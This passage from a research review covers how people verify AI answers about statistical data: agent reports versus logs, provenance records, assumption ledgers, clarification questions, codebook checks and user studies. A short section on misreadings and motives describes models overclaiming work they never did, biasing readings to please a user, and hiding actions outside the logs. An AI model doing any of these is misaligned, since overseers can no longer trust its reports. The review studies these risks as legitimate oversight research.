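The same comparison works for a codebook, even though those questions were not about data. If a model reports that it checked the missing-value codes, a reviewer can see from the log whether it opened the file that lists them. Opening the file doesn't prove that the model applied the codes.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what reports omit. They drew up 4,799 questions about what happened during 37 programming tasks and had a language model answer them from different records.

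| Record available to the reader | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown on the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including internal reasoning | 92.7% |

When asked, the agents themselves answered 93.6 percent of the questions correctly, so anyone who knew what to ask could get the information. In most of the gaps that two human annotators examined, the report mentioned the matter but gave too little detail. Adding the evidence to such reports raised the score by about 19 points, while adding only a mention made no detectable difference. However, the researchers could see the reference answers when they chose the evidence.

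For a data question, this suggests that a reviewer gains a lot from seeing the filter itself and almost nothing from reading "I filtered the data to the relevant population." Handing over everything is not a good solution either, because the terminal text was almost four times as long as the reports, and Xu and colleagues' readers were language models, which don't tire of reading as people do.

### Keeping the parts together

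Provenance is the history of where a result came from. The usual standard for recording it is the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV, which describes *entities*, *activities* and *agents*. In the March example, the data and the code list are entities, the query is an activity, and the model is an agent.

This is enough to reconstruct how the 4.3 came about. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that such records show what a system ran but not why a claim is correct. That is true of the March query. A complete PROV record of it would contain the U without any sign that it was the wrong choice, and the editor would still have to compare the U with the code list and the question. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that records for AI agents include each claim in the answer and links to the evidence that supports or contradicts it. A reviewer could then go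 straight from "down 0.4 points" to the query behind it.

Kulikowski's metadata format also records review. For every statement, it separately stores the evidence behind it, how it was produced, and whether anyone has reviewed it. A statement written by a language model keeps that label after a person accepts it. Each acceptance also has a stated scope, so approving one variable's description does not approve another's. This guards against a common problem, where one signature on a file is taken as approval of everything in it.

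Shared formats are at an early stage. The National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body, is running a 12-month pilot, announced in October, of a minimum provenance record for AI systems that retrieve scholarly content (NISO, 2026). The pilot focuses mainly on attribution and usage statistics for publishers, so the record may not cover filters and codes.

Systems with traceable results may answer a narrower range of questions. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Methodological News, June Quarter 2026* (2026) compares two ways of giving a model the bureau's tables. When the model queried a structured graph of variables and places, its results were traceable and it was more accurate on lookups and rankings. When it searched text summaries of the same tables, it could answer a wider range of questions, such as requests to describe an area. The bureau suggests sending each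 question to whichever system suits it, but gives no figures.

### Writing down assumptions before the work starts

A reviewer can check a model's reading against the question only if the model states that reading, and models seldom do so unprompted. *ConDABench* explains that one interpretation usually has a slightly higher probability than the others, so the model keeps choosing it and never mentions the rest.

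*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, has to record its interpretation, definitions and conventions in a ledger before it derives anything. Later steps cite the ledger entries they depend on, so a researcher who rejects an assumption can find every result that relied on it. For the March question, an entry such as "unadjusted series" would have let the editor object before seeing any number. But the ledger contains only the choices that the model recognized as choices, and the paper acknowledges that the model will miss some.

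In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, Hammad and Nojiri (2026) describe a system that writes code for particle physics analyses. Before it writes any code, one component identifies at most three risky phrases in the request and offers two interpretations of each. After the code has run, another component traces every reported quantity back to its origin, in the form "A computed as B → C → D". A third compares this description with the original request and lists possible mismatches for a person to inspect.

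The tracing step is particularly useful because it turns code into something a subject expert can read. Because it starts from what the program does, it also catches choices that nobody thought to state. But the tracer is a language model, and Hammad and Nojiri warn that it has many failure modes and needs a long, carefully tested prompt. A reviewer who relies on it should keep the code at hand.

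### Asking the user

Instead of stating an assumption, a system can prompt the user for clarification. *AmbiSQL* (2025) looks for ambiguous parts of a database question, prompts the user to clarify each one, and then checks the rewritten request for new ambiguities before any query runs. Its questions often include descriptions from the documentation so that the user can see what the options mean.

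Users soon tire of such questions, so it matters which ones a system asks. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) assigns a probability to each possible reading and asks the question that it expects to reduce the uncertainty most. If there are four equally likely readings, the uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A question that splits them two and two leaves 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit. A question that separates one reading from the other three leaves no uncertainty a quarter of the time and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the rest of the time. Its expected gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58, or about 0.81 bits, so the even split is better.

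Some ambiguities make no difference to the answer, but the rule that Stoisser and colleagues proposed would have a model ask for clarification whenever more than one reading is possible. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a system that asks only when the readings lead to different results. The system compares the results by running the competing queries, including on versions of the data in which it has filled in or corrected doubtful values.

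In their example, a user wants total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order has no amount. Summing all orders and summing only completed ones both give $100, because SQL skips the missing value. If the pending order turns out to be worth $50, the totals are $150 and $100, so the system needs information about whether to include pending orders. If it is worth nothing, including it doesn't change the total.

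Liang and colleagues tested this on 120 simulated sales tasks, each with one ambiguity in the question and three doubts about duplicate records.

| Approach | Wrong answers in 1,920 trials | Questions per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Run one query and return its answer | 580 | 0 |
| Ask about everything | 0 | 4 |
| Ask only when a choice changes the answer | 0 | About 0.8 |

About 79 percent of the questions in the middle row were irrelevant to the result. The zeros depend on the simulated users always answering truthfully and on the right reading always being among the candidates. A real user may not know whether pending orders count, and a model's candidates may not include the right reading.

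Two readings of a question can also give the same answer only because of the current data. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues took 1,206 pairs of queries, each pair representing two readings of the same question, and swapped two values in one column. In 424 cases, or 35 percent, the two queries agreed before the swap and disagreed afterwards. The two readings of the March unemployment rate could likewise diverge when the data change, so if somebody will reuse a query, it is better to ask which reading is intended even when today's answers match.

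### Automatic checks against the codebook

Software can do part of the reviewer's comparison. For example, an agency could record that questions about monthly changes in unemployment require the code S. A program could then reject any query that used U for such a question before the editor saw a figure.

In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) built such a system for company data. It checks each query against approved definitions, including the measure's formula, the required filters, the level of detail and the rows the user may see. If a check fails, the model gets a list of the faults and up to three chances to correct them. The user receives the answer with the query, the definitions, the filters and any warnings, which is most of what a reviewer needs.

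On 40 questions about real US vehicle-safety data, Claude Opus 4.8 returned the correct values every time with the full system and 68 percent of the time with the approved definitions but no checks. Pillai wrote the reference queries for this test by hand. On a synthetic benchmark of 100 questions, the figures were 95.1 percent with the full system and 50.0 percent with the definitions but no checks.

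The difference cannot all be credited to checking, because only the full system received the rules on which rows each user could see and the conventions for interpreting dates and ambiguous terms. In the synthetic test, the checks led to a revision on just 9 of 82 questions, so most of the improvement probably came from the extra documentation. The absence of rule violations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same checks were used for scoring.

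Pillai's harder test shows the limits more clearly. Four models answered 40 questions designed to cause trouble, some of which asked for measures the company had never defined. No model broke a rule the software enforced, not even Llama 3.3, which got only about a quarter of its answers right. But when asked for a "year-over-year change", Opus 4.8 made up a formula in all three runs instead of refusing. A program can more easily check that a required filter is present than recognize that a plausible formula has no official definition.

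Checks that involve more judgement produce more false alarms. Kulikowski screened the data and code behind articles in six political science journals for linear statistical models applied to mismatched variables, such as counts or yes-or-no answers. He could link the analysis to its variable in 1,440 of 4,868 datasets, and the screen flagged 965 of those, about two thirds. An AI-assisted review of 119 flagged cases confirmed 55 percent. Kulikowski treats a flag as a reason to look again, because either the analysis or the metadata may be wrong. That seems right, but it leaves reviewers with many cases to check.

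The World Bank's narrower approach checks the figures in a model's answer against the retrieved data. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) has the model link each figure to an entry in that data. A separate program compares the two and displays a mark only if they match under a stated rule, such as rounding to one decimal place. The Philippine economy grew by 5.7 percent in 2024, so "6 percent" would receive the mark if the rule allowed rounding to whole numbers, but not if it required an exact match. The model cannot add the mark itself, because the program that displays the answer controls it.

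Like a structured query, this check doesn't catch a wrong choice of series, so both the 4.7 and the 4.3 in the unadjusted data would pass. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer. A reviewer could reduce that risk by reading the series name behind the mark, if the display includes "not seasonally adjusted".

### Misreadings and motives

A query record shows what a model did with the data, but little about why. Suppose one model picks the unadjusted series because it overlooked the adjustment, and another picks it because the editor seemed to hope for a large fall. The record shows the same U for both. The editor can reject both answers, which is what matters for the article, but learns nothing about the second model's tendency to please.

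The check is even weaker when the documentation allows more than one defensible reading. A model could choose the reading that favored a particular conclusion, state that reading openly, and run exactly the query it described. The record would be consistent, so the bias might show only in a pattern across many questions or in a test designed to detect it.

Deliberate concealment is harder to detect, because a log covers only the actions that pass through the software that keeps it. If a model can write its own log, or reach the data by an unrecorded route, the log is no more reliable than the model's own report. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a report that the agent's own transcript contradicts, which avoids the question of motive. They can then show that an agent never opened a file it claimed to have read, but not whether it lost track or meant to deceive.

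## What people find when they check

People can use a complete record to catch a misreading only if they read it and notice the problem. In May 2026 the Urban Institute, a US research organization, published an evaluation in which experts checked AI answers about education and work. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez compiled 100 questions that a parent, researcher, congressional aide or careers adviser might ask, and put them to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They sent each question separately and without special instructions, much as an ordinary user would have in early 2026.

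The experts found critical accuracy problems far more often when a question called for particular data.

| Type of request | Answers with critical accuracy problems |
|---|---|
| General questions | 17% |
| Questions about specific institutions | 58% |
| Requests for code | 79% |

The models could usually explain what a term meant, but they often failed to find the enrollment at one school or the earnings of one program's graduates. Some answered a different question from the one the user asked. Tyagi and her co-authors also report that incorrect information was difficult to detect, and the experts spent their time tracing claims back to sources. This is slow because a reviewer checking the earnings of one program's graduates, for example, has to find the right dataset, release, institution and graduating class before comparing the published number with the answer.

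More than 60 percent of the citations, which were supposed to shorten the search, had significant or critical problems. Answers with citations were no more accurate than answers without them, and naming the right source in the prompt did not help either. A model still has to retrieve the figure from the right database, and this step improved when Mendoza and colleagues connected a model to federal data.

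All three models have successors, whose error rates are probably lower. The evaluation also measured how often the answers were wrong, not how often people notice the errors. Its reviewers knew the subject and were looking for mistakes.

On 15 October the same three researchers published a follow-up, *Improving How LLMs Handle Education and Workforce Pathway Data* (2026), which they describe as an expert-led evaluation of "AI-readiness enhancements". Expert scores from before and after such changes can show whether errors became less common, but the scores alone can't show whether the remaining errors became easier to spot.

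### Expert reviewers get tired

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, tried to reduce the burden on expert reviewers while building a tool to test how well models understand federal statistics. According to *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data*, from America's DataHub, the experts who tried the tool did not know the software well. They had to judge the questions, the datasets and the answers of several models, with and without extra context. NORC worried that they would tire and leave assessments unfinished, so it gave them a workspace with 25 prepared pairs of questions and answers, links to the datasets, instructions with screenshots, and a form for their comments.

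NORC says this made the feedback more consistent, but gives no figures for errors caught or missed. An office that wants people to check AI answers could still copy the arrangement, because reviewers who have to find the dataset first have less patience for reading it.

NORC also found that models frequently miss footnotes, release notes and revision notes unless the prompt mentions them, so a reviewer short of time might check those first. It warns against insisting on one expected answer, since several analyses can be valid. A reviewer who only compares a figure with a reference number may reject a good answer based on a different but defensible definition.

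### Citations raise trust, even random ones

Most users will not trace a claim the way the Urban Institute's experts did. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how users react to citations. Participants received answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. They reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

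Participants who checked the citations reported less trust, perhaps partly because they found bad sources. But people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check, so the result does not prove that checking lowers trust.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a similar weakness in people evaluating answers. Their judgements depended strongly on an answer's fluency and use of citations, both of which can mask factual errors. Together with the Urban Institute's result, this is worrying because citations that make an answer more convincing without making it more likely to be right can leave readers worse off.

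These studies concern citations in ordinary chatbot answers. A query record is better evidence than a citation, because the query produced the figure. But a reader who never opens the record doesn't benefit from that, and may trust the answer more just because there is a "view query" button below it.

### What analysts look at

Professional data analysts check more carefully. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 of them verify analyses that an AI assistant had produced. The analysts could see the assistant's explanation, its code, summary charts, and the data table after each step.

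Analysts often began by working out what the AI had done. Once they noticed a problem, they turned to the data and considered whether the result made sense. They also used the tables to understand steps in the code, and the code to understand strange tables. An analyst who starts with what the AI did may never reach the data if the explanation sounds reasonable and the code looks tidy.

Gu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented example. An analyst at an online shop asks an AI assistant how many items bought in November were later returned. The assistant answers 5. The analyst reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. Two of the analyst's colleagues who did the work by hand got 2, because they counted distinct products and the assistant had counted units. The file has one column for the quantity ordered and another for the product's identifier, so a reviewer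 who compared the code with a description of those columns could have seen that the assistant had chosen between two possible readings of "items".

Gu and colleagues concluded that designers should make the AI's assumptions about the data more visible, but their study was qualitative and did not measure whether any feature helped analysts catch more errors.

People can distrust a model without having a way to check its output. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), a study of 18 data visualization practitioners, most said they did not fully trust the models they used. One had a rule never to trust a model's output. When the output was poor, nine gave the model more context or guidance and eight started over. About four had the model check its own work, and three asked it for explanations. A model that has misread a column may well misread it again when it checks, unless somebody gives it the column's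 definition.

Warnings can direct people's attention, but they may do so least effectively where documentation matters most. *MUSE* (2026) describes a tool that warns users about possible mistakes by data science agents. In a small user study, participants succeeded in 50 percent of cases with a version that showed no explicit warnings, and in 90 percent with either MUSE or a third version. The agents' most common mistake was making unverified assumptions about the structure or meaning of the data, which accounted for 56 percent of mistakes. Another 16 percent came from not inspecting missing data.

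Participants paid less attention to warnings about interpretation than to other warnings. They revised the work after two such warnings and asked about one. These numbers are tiny, but a plausible reason is that a user who reads that the agent may have misunderstood a column can't do much without knowing what the column means. A warning that included the codebook entry might be easier to act on, though the study did not test this.

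People sometimes catch an error just by looking at the result. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures in one AI agent system in everyday use. The system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 governance checks, which reported no problem during most of the incidents. The most productive way to detect the failures was for a person to look at the output as a user would. This is partly because the researchers chose to study failures that the tests had missed. The finding also provides little evidence about errors such as a plausible average wage of 490 instead of 500, which nobody would notice by looking.

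### When the reviewer can read the query

People who know SQL should be well placed to check a model's query. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 database questions to 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten wrote their own queries. The other ten used a commercial product, based on GPT-4o, that drafted queries they could read, edit and run.

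The product's users took 31 percent less time per question, but they answered only 46 percent correctly, compared with 64 percent for those who wrote their own. With so few participants, this 18-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points when one session in which the product kept timing out is excluded. Both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the product and 4.2 without.

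The product blocked queries that would not run, so its users mostly saw queries that ran and returned a plausible table. Most wrong answers were silent errors. In recordings of participants thinking aloud, positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer, so a reviewer's impression that a query is right is weak evidence of its correctness.

Every question also came with a hint that named the relevant columns and operations, sometimes in wording close to SQL. Both groups thus had some of the documentation a reviewer would want, yet the product's users still submitted wrong answers to more than half the questions. Nobody did the tasks without hints, so we can't tell how much they helped. The accuracy scores cover only the final answers, so they don't show how many of the model's mistakes the users found and corrected.

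Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an earlier study in which Ning and colleagues compared editing a model's SQL query directly with using one of three repair aids: a step-by-step breakdown, a diagram or a conversation with the system. None of the aids made a significant difference to accuracy or speed, although participants preferred the step-by-step breakdown. Ning and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement mainly to the difficulty of the errors, and noted that the aids did little to help people verify their repairs.

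*SQLucid* (2024) had more success with an interface that connects each part of the question to the matching part of the query. Its designers concluded from earlier research that non-experts want short, well-organized explanations, because a full account of a complex query in ordinary English can become too long to use. In a study with 30 participants, people completed 85 percent of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67 and 56 percent with two older systems. They were also more confident with SQLucid. It may have worked better than an explanation they could only read because they could see how the query reflected their words and change it on the spot.

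### When the reviewer cannot

Many people who ask a model about data do not know SQL. For *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024) recruited 97 undergraduates without programming experience. Each judged 30 answers to database questions, 17 right and 13 wrong. They could see the question, the column names, a few sample records and the result, but not the query.

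One group also saw the model's confidence score. A second group saw the score and the words in the question that had influenced the model most. A third saw all this plus every step of the query in plain English. The table's last column is the share of wrong answers that people rejected minus the share of right answers that they rejected.

| What the explanation contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Difference in rejection rates |
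|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 68.8% | 49.5% | 18.3 points |
| Score and influential words | 68.6% | 48.6% | 17.1 points |
| Score, words and steps in plain English | 72.8% | 45.3% | 18.0 points |

The difference between the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong answers they accepted was almost the same in all three groups. This difference would be 100 points for a perfect reviewer and zero for somebody who accepted everything, rejected everything or tossed a coin. People with the fullest explanation accepted slightly more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, so they were more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. They also spent significantly longer reading.

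Checking achieved little overall. Participants judged 60 percent of the answers correctly, when accepting every answer would have made them right 57 percent of the time. About 36 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 43 percent of all answers, and they rejected 30 percent of the correct ones. Under the formula for undetected misreadings, these results mean that about 23 in 100 answers would be errors the reviewer missed.

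The conditions were generous in some ways, since participants had ten practice questions and learned after every judgement whether they had been right. But the model was much weaker than current ones, and students working for course credit may be less careful than an editor whose name is on the article. Every group had some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Nobody received definitions of the columns, and a plain-English step such as "keep the rows where ctype is 1" doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what ctype or 1 means.

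### The closest experiment so far

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested an explanation that needs no knowledge of code. When a user hovers over a number, a small panel shows the steps behind it. In one example, a chatbot reports that 31.3 percent of shoppers abandoned their carts. The panel shows that this number covers mobile users in South Africa and is the difference between the 67.3 percent who put something in a cart and the 36 percent who reached the checkout. The reader can see that it is a share of all these users, not only of those who put something in a cart.

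Law and colleagues asked 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis to rate ten statements about an online shop, six of them correct and four wrong. Ratings ran from −3 ("very inaccurate") to +3 ("very accurate"). One group saw only the statements, another also saw Python code and its output, and the third saw the panels.

| What participants saw | Average rating, correct statements | Average rating, wrong statements | Difference |
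|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Panels, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. Showing code lowered the ratings of wrong statements to the middle of the scale, and showing the panels lowered them to well below it. Unlike the explanations in Rai and colleagues' study, the panels lowered ratings of wrong statements without lowering ratings of correct ones.

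Much of this advantage may come from the color. In the panel group, the researchers had marked each wrong claim in red, along with the part of the panel that conflicted with it, so participants only had to believe the marks rather than find the errors themselves. Law and colleagues intend the marks for a fact-checking tool in which an AI agent would decide what to mark. That agent might miss errors or flag correct claims, but in the experiment every mark was right. The experiment also had no group that saw the same panels in plain black, so we can't tell how much the steps themselves helped.

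The code group is in some ways more informative, because its members had to find the errors themselves. Two of the wrong statements came from a missing filter. One was that email brought in 45 percent of traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but the code had no age filter, so the figure was for all ages. Comparing the statement with the output would not have revealed the error, because 45 appeared in both. A reviewer had to notice that the code never mentioned age. One participant wrote that "the facts mostly matched the code outputs and calculations" and concluded that they seemed accurate.

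The same team ran an earlier experiment in which all ten statements were correct. The average rating was 0.93 for the statements alone, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with panels. That extra trust was justified, but more than half of the code group had little or no coding experience. Some may have matched numbers in the output, and others may have found code reassuring.

Participants who saw the errors in red also rated the chatbot less reliable overall, at 0.77 compared with 1.80 in the code group. The lower rating is more realistic, since four in ten statements were wrong. A company that sells a chatbot may not want a feature that lowers its reliability rating. The experiment measured impressions, not decisions. Law and colleagues also caution that someone who doubts a claim may still not know how to correct it.

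### Documentation of AI systems

Researchers have spent longer studying a related kind of documentation, which describes AI systems themselves, including their training data, intended uses and known limits. Much of it aims to help companies, regulators and users oversee those systems. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed formats and 22 papers with evidence about how such documentation works in practice. Only eight of the 37 proposals included any evidence of their own.

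The review finds that documentation might improve oversight in four ways. It can show people downstream what a system is suitable for, help teams work together on risks, prompt its writers to think about ethics, and encourage better development habits. In practice, however, staff often have too little time or incentive to write documentation, it fits badly into their daily work, and people who find a problem may not be able to act on it.

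Winecoff and Bogen used a qualitative method and selected papers for their relevance, so their review does not estimate how often documentation changes or improves a decision. Two of its practical points also apply to data. A technical report of more than 50 pages may suit researchers but be inaccessible to other readers, and organizations should record their procedures as they go, because nobody can work them out later from the finished product. Similarly, a model's query is easy to save when it runs but may be impossible to recover a month later.

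### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have shown reviewers the same wrong answers with and without data documentation. Law and colleagues kept the statements the same but varied how much of the chatbot's work people saw. Rai and colleagues varied the explanation. Ipeirotis and Zheng suggest, only as future work, planting errors and counting how many of them users catch.

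The experiment would need four groups, because documentation and query records may work only in combination. Suppose reviewers receive a model's answer about US unemployment in March 2026, "4.3 percent, down 0.4 points", and the model used the unadjusted series by mistake.

| What the group sees besides the question and answer | What a careful reviewer could notice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Little, unless they remember the official figures |
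| The definitions of the adjustment codes | That there are two series, but not which one the model used |
| The query, including the code U | That the model made a choice, if they can guess what U means |
| The definitions and the query | That the model used the unadjusted series |

The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to groups, and everyone would judge the same mix of right and wrong answers. Those answers would have to be written or selected in advance, because if a model also received the documentation and produced new ones, any benefit to the reviewers could not be separated from the benefit to the model. The wrong answers should come from queries that run normally, and nothing should be marked in red.

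Rai and colleagues counted rejections. Researchers should also record how long people take and ask them for their reasons. Someone who rejects the March figure because 4.3 percent "sounds low" has not found the error.

The study would not have to be very large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of wrong answers caught from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

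*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent judgements of wrong answers. For a rise from 45 to 60 percent, that is about 170. Judgements by one person tend to resemble each other, however. If each reviewer sees six wrong answers and the correlation between their judgements is 0.2, the number doubles to 340, or 57 reviewers per group. Four groups would need 228 people, about two and a half times as many as in one of Law and colleagues' experiments. Showing that the definitions and the query help more together than their separate effects would suggest takes a larger sample.

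The choice of reviewers matters as much as their number. Editors and civil servants working to a normal deadline would better represent ordinary checking than students or paid volunteers. The documentation should also come in two lengths, a single entry and a full manual, because even experts in the study by Liao and colleagues did far better at writing queries with short notes than with a document of a few pages. In a later round, the researchers could make wrong answers rarer, closer to the error rate of a good current model, and test whether people who have just approved twenty correct answers still read the definition for the next one.

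## When documentation misleads both the model and the reviewer

A reviewer who checks a query against a codebook assumes that the codebook is right. In the weekly-pay example, suppose the codebook says that −1 means "not stated", but the survey team used it to mean "no paid work". The model follows the codebook, leaves out the −1 and reports an average of 500, when the correct average across all five people is 400. The reviewer sees that the query follows the codebook and approves it.

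Neither the model nor the reviewer made a mistake with the information they had. Here the query record and the definition make a wrong answer look verified, although they would have exposed the wrong adjustment code in the March unemployment example.

### What a wrong entry does to the error rate

In the best case of the earlier illustration, 4.5 percent of all answers were undetected misreadings. Now suppose that 5 percent of answers rest on a wrong codebook entry, and that reviewers who use the same entry catch none of them. If the other answers are as before, the undetected share is

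0.05 + 0.95 × 0.045 = 0.093

or about 9 percent. More careful reviewing helps less than one might expect, because it only affects the second term. These figures are again illustrative.

| Situation | Undetected |
|---|---|
| All entries correct | 4.5% |
| 5 percent of answers rest on a wrong entry | 9.3% |
| Same, but reviewers miss half as many ordinary misreadings | 7.1% |
| Same as the second row, but an independent check cuts the 5 percent to 2 | 6.4% |

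Even perfect reviewers would leave 5 percent of answers wrong if they relied on the codebook alone. A single incorrect entry can cause this if it describes a frequently used variable.

There is little evidence on how often entries are wrong. Wretblad, Holmström and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic SQL Column Descriptions and Their Impact on Text-to-SQL Performance*, had two SQL experts rate the human-written column descriptions in BIRD. The experts rated 40 percent as perfect, 39 percent as somewhat correct and only 1.9 percent as incorrect. The remaining columns had no description or one the experts couldn't judge. In this benchmark, incomplete entries were far more common than false ones.

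Other documentation may be worse. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes a recheck that used GPT-4.1 mini to review 100 annotations about how machine-learning papers produced their data. Human checkers had already approved the annotations, but 26 percent were wrong. The checkers often overlooked small details.

### Evidence from outside the codebook

To catch a wrong entry, somebody has to compare it with independent evidence. For the pay column, this could be the questionnaire or a second column on employment status. If everyone with the code −1 also reported having no job, "not stated" is probably wrong. A second dataset, such as payroll records for the same people, would be a stronger check but is harder to get.

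Software can sometimes compare a column's name with its contents. Helwig built seven columns whose names did not match their contents. Four had names such as "credit_card_number" but held ordinary numbers or text, and three had names such as "c7" but held valid card numbers, bank account numbers or email addresses. Rosetta classified all seven correctly because it used the values. This is only a demonstration on seven invented columns, and the method needs values with a recognizable structure, which a code such as −1 lacks.

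Asking a second person to read the codebook is a weaker test, because it can show that an entry is clear but not that it is true. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a paper on codebooks for classifying text, proposes that two experts who work separately, with only the codebook, should reach almost perfect agreement. But two people who read "−1 = not stated" will agree perfectly even if the entry is wrong.

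When a model's answers are wrong, an agency also needs to know whether to blame the entry or the model. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) sets out an audit for codebooks that models use to label documents:

1. Find the categories where the model does badly.
2. Locate the pattern in the errors.
3. Decide whether the cause is the codebook, the model, or the reference labels.
4. Revise only the entries with a defect that can be repaired.
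5. Test the revised codebook on documents that played no part in the diagnosis.

The model and its settings stay fixed, so any change in performance comes from the codebook. The same procedure should work for a data dictionary, provided that the correct answers come from a source other than the dictionary. If an agency derived its reference answers from a faulty entry, the audit would score the wrong answer as right.

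### When a model writes the documentation

Agencies have started to use language models to write and edit metadata, so the text that guides one model may come from another. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which compiles financial statistics with central banks, has built a tool called the Metadata AI Editor. Bogdanova, Erdem and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing metadata with generative AI*, explain how it works:

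1. A statistician uploads an SDMX file and selects the field to edit.
2. A language model edits the text, using the bank's style rules and reference files such as the official names of its member central banks.
3. The statistician sees the changes for each series and can accept them, revert them or rewrite the text.
4. The tool produces a new SDMX file.

Bogdanova and colleagues warn that generative AI both uses and produces metadata, so "any wrong input would propagate across the system in a never-ending loop". For example, a model might misstate how a series handles missing months. The agency publishes the text, and another model uses it to draft the description of a related series. The mistake then appears in two official documents that seem to confirm each other.

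The accept-or-revert step guards against bad edits because the statistician can see exactly what the model changed. It is much weaker against errors already in the text. If the old text describes month-end rates as monthly averages and the model corrects only the grammar, nothing draws attention to the false statement. Bogdanova and colleagues do not report how many bad edits statisticians caught.

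The World Bank's *Generative AI for Metadata Quality* similarly requires people to review AI-written metadata before publication, because models can produce plausible but wrong descriptions, especially of country-specific matters. Its *Metadata Augmentation Methodology* describes another tool, in which software groups similar variables and a model writes a name and a short description for each group. The model works from the variables' labels, so a wrong label could affect the description of the whole group.

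### How often model-written documentation is wrong

Three studies have measured this in different ways. Wretblad and colleagues first had GPT-4o improve BIRD's existing descriptions and later had six models write descriptions from the table structure and sample rows. People rated the results.

In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in 30 Croissant fields for each of 102 datasets, using the papers that introduced them. The fields ranged from the license to how the creators had collected the data. Twenty-two annotators compared the entries with the papers and gave 9,595 ratings. Helwig removed all the names from a set of databases and had his system describe each table's contents. A language model then judged the descriptions.

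| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Improve human-written column descriptions (Wretblad and colleagues) | 71% perfect, less than 0.1% incorrect |
| Write column descriptions from scratch (Wretblad and colleagues) | 3.9% to 22% incorrect, depending on the model |
| Fill in Croissant fields from a paper (Arda and colleagues) | 16.6% of ratings partly or wholly incorrect |
| Describe tables without any names (Helwig) | 55 of 67 tables described; 50 of those identified correctly, 1 clearly wrong |

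The rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, tasks and standards. But the first two rows suggest that it is safer to use a model to edit existing text than to write new text, which supports how the BIS uses it. The models in those rows date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

A better model would still lack information that is not in the database. Wretblad and colleagues sorted database columns by how much a reader could learn from their names and data. On a scale from 1 (incorrect) to 4 (perfect), GPT-4o's descriptions averaged 3.83 for self-evident columns, such as a birth date, but only 1.93 for columns that nobody could describe without outside documentation, such as one called A11. These scores are probably too high, because GPT-4o had helped write the reference descriptions. It was the only model that ever declined to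 describe a column, but it declined only 3 of the 17 that needed outside documentation, and it also declined 17 self-evident ones.

In Arda and colleagues' study, 43 percent of the ratings that reported an error said the entry was incomplete, 19.5 percent said the information belonged in another field, and 9.7 percent said the model had made something up. Only about 1.6 percent of all ratings reported invented content. This is encouraging, but a reviewer may find an omission harder to notice than a false statement. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a fluent description of a survey that it should have mentioned that care homes were excluded.

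Reviewers may also be influenced by the draft they review. Arda and colleagues' annotators corrected Sonnet 4.5's entries instead of writing their own, and the corrected entries became the reference answers. Against those answers, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.861, while the best of the other systems scored 0.709. Arda and colleagues left Sonnet 4.5 out of the ranking because its score largely reflects agreement with its own output. When they re-annotated ten papers using drafts from a different model, the new reference answers favored that model.

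An agency could measure this effect by having someone write a sample of entries without seeing the model's draft. *What is a protest anyway?* lists a related open question, whether a model's help makes analysts too confident that their codebook is complete.

A second model cannot yet fully replace a human reviewer. When Wretblad and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the descriptions, its agreement with people was poor, between 0.12 and 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Arda and colleagues had more success with GLM-5, which matched the human verdict on 71.5 percent of a set of difficult entries, about as often as two people matched each other. But GLM-5 was more lenient than the humans in 45 of its 57 disagreements with them, which is a weakness in a safeguard.

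### Text that helps a model but not a person

Wretblad and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions helped models write database queries. The table shows execution accuracy for three of the six models.

| Descriptions supplied | GPT-4o | Qwen2 72B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
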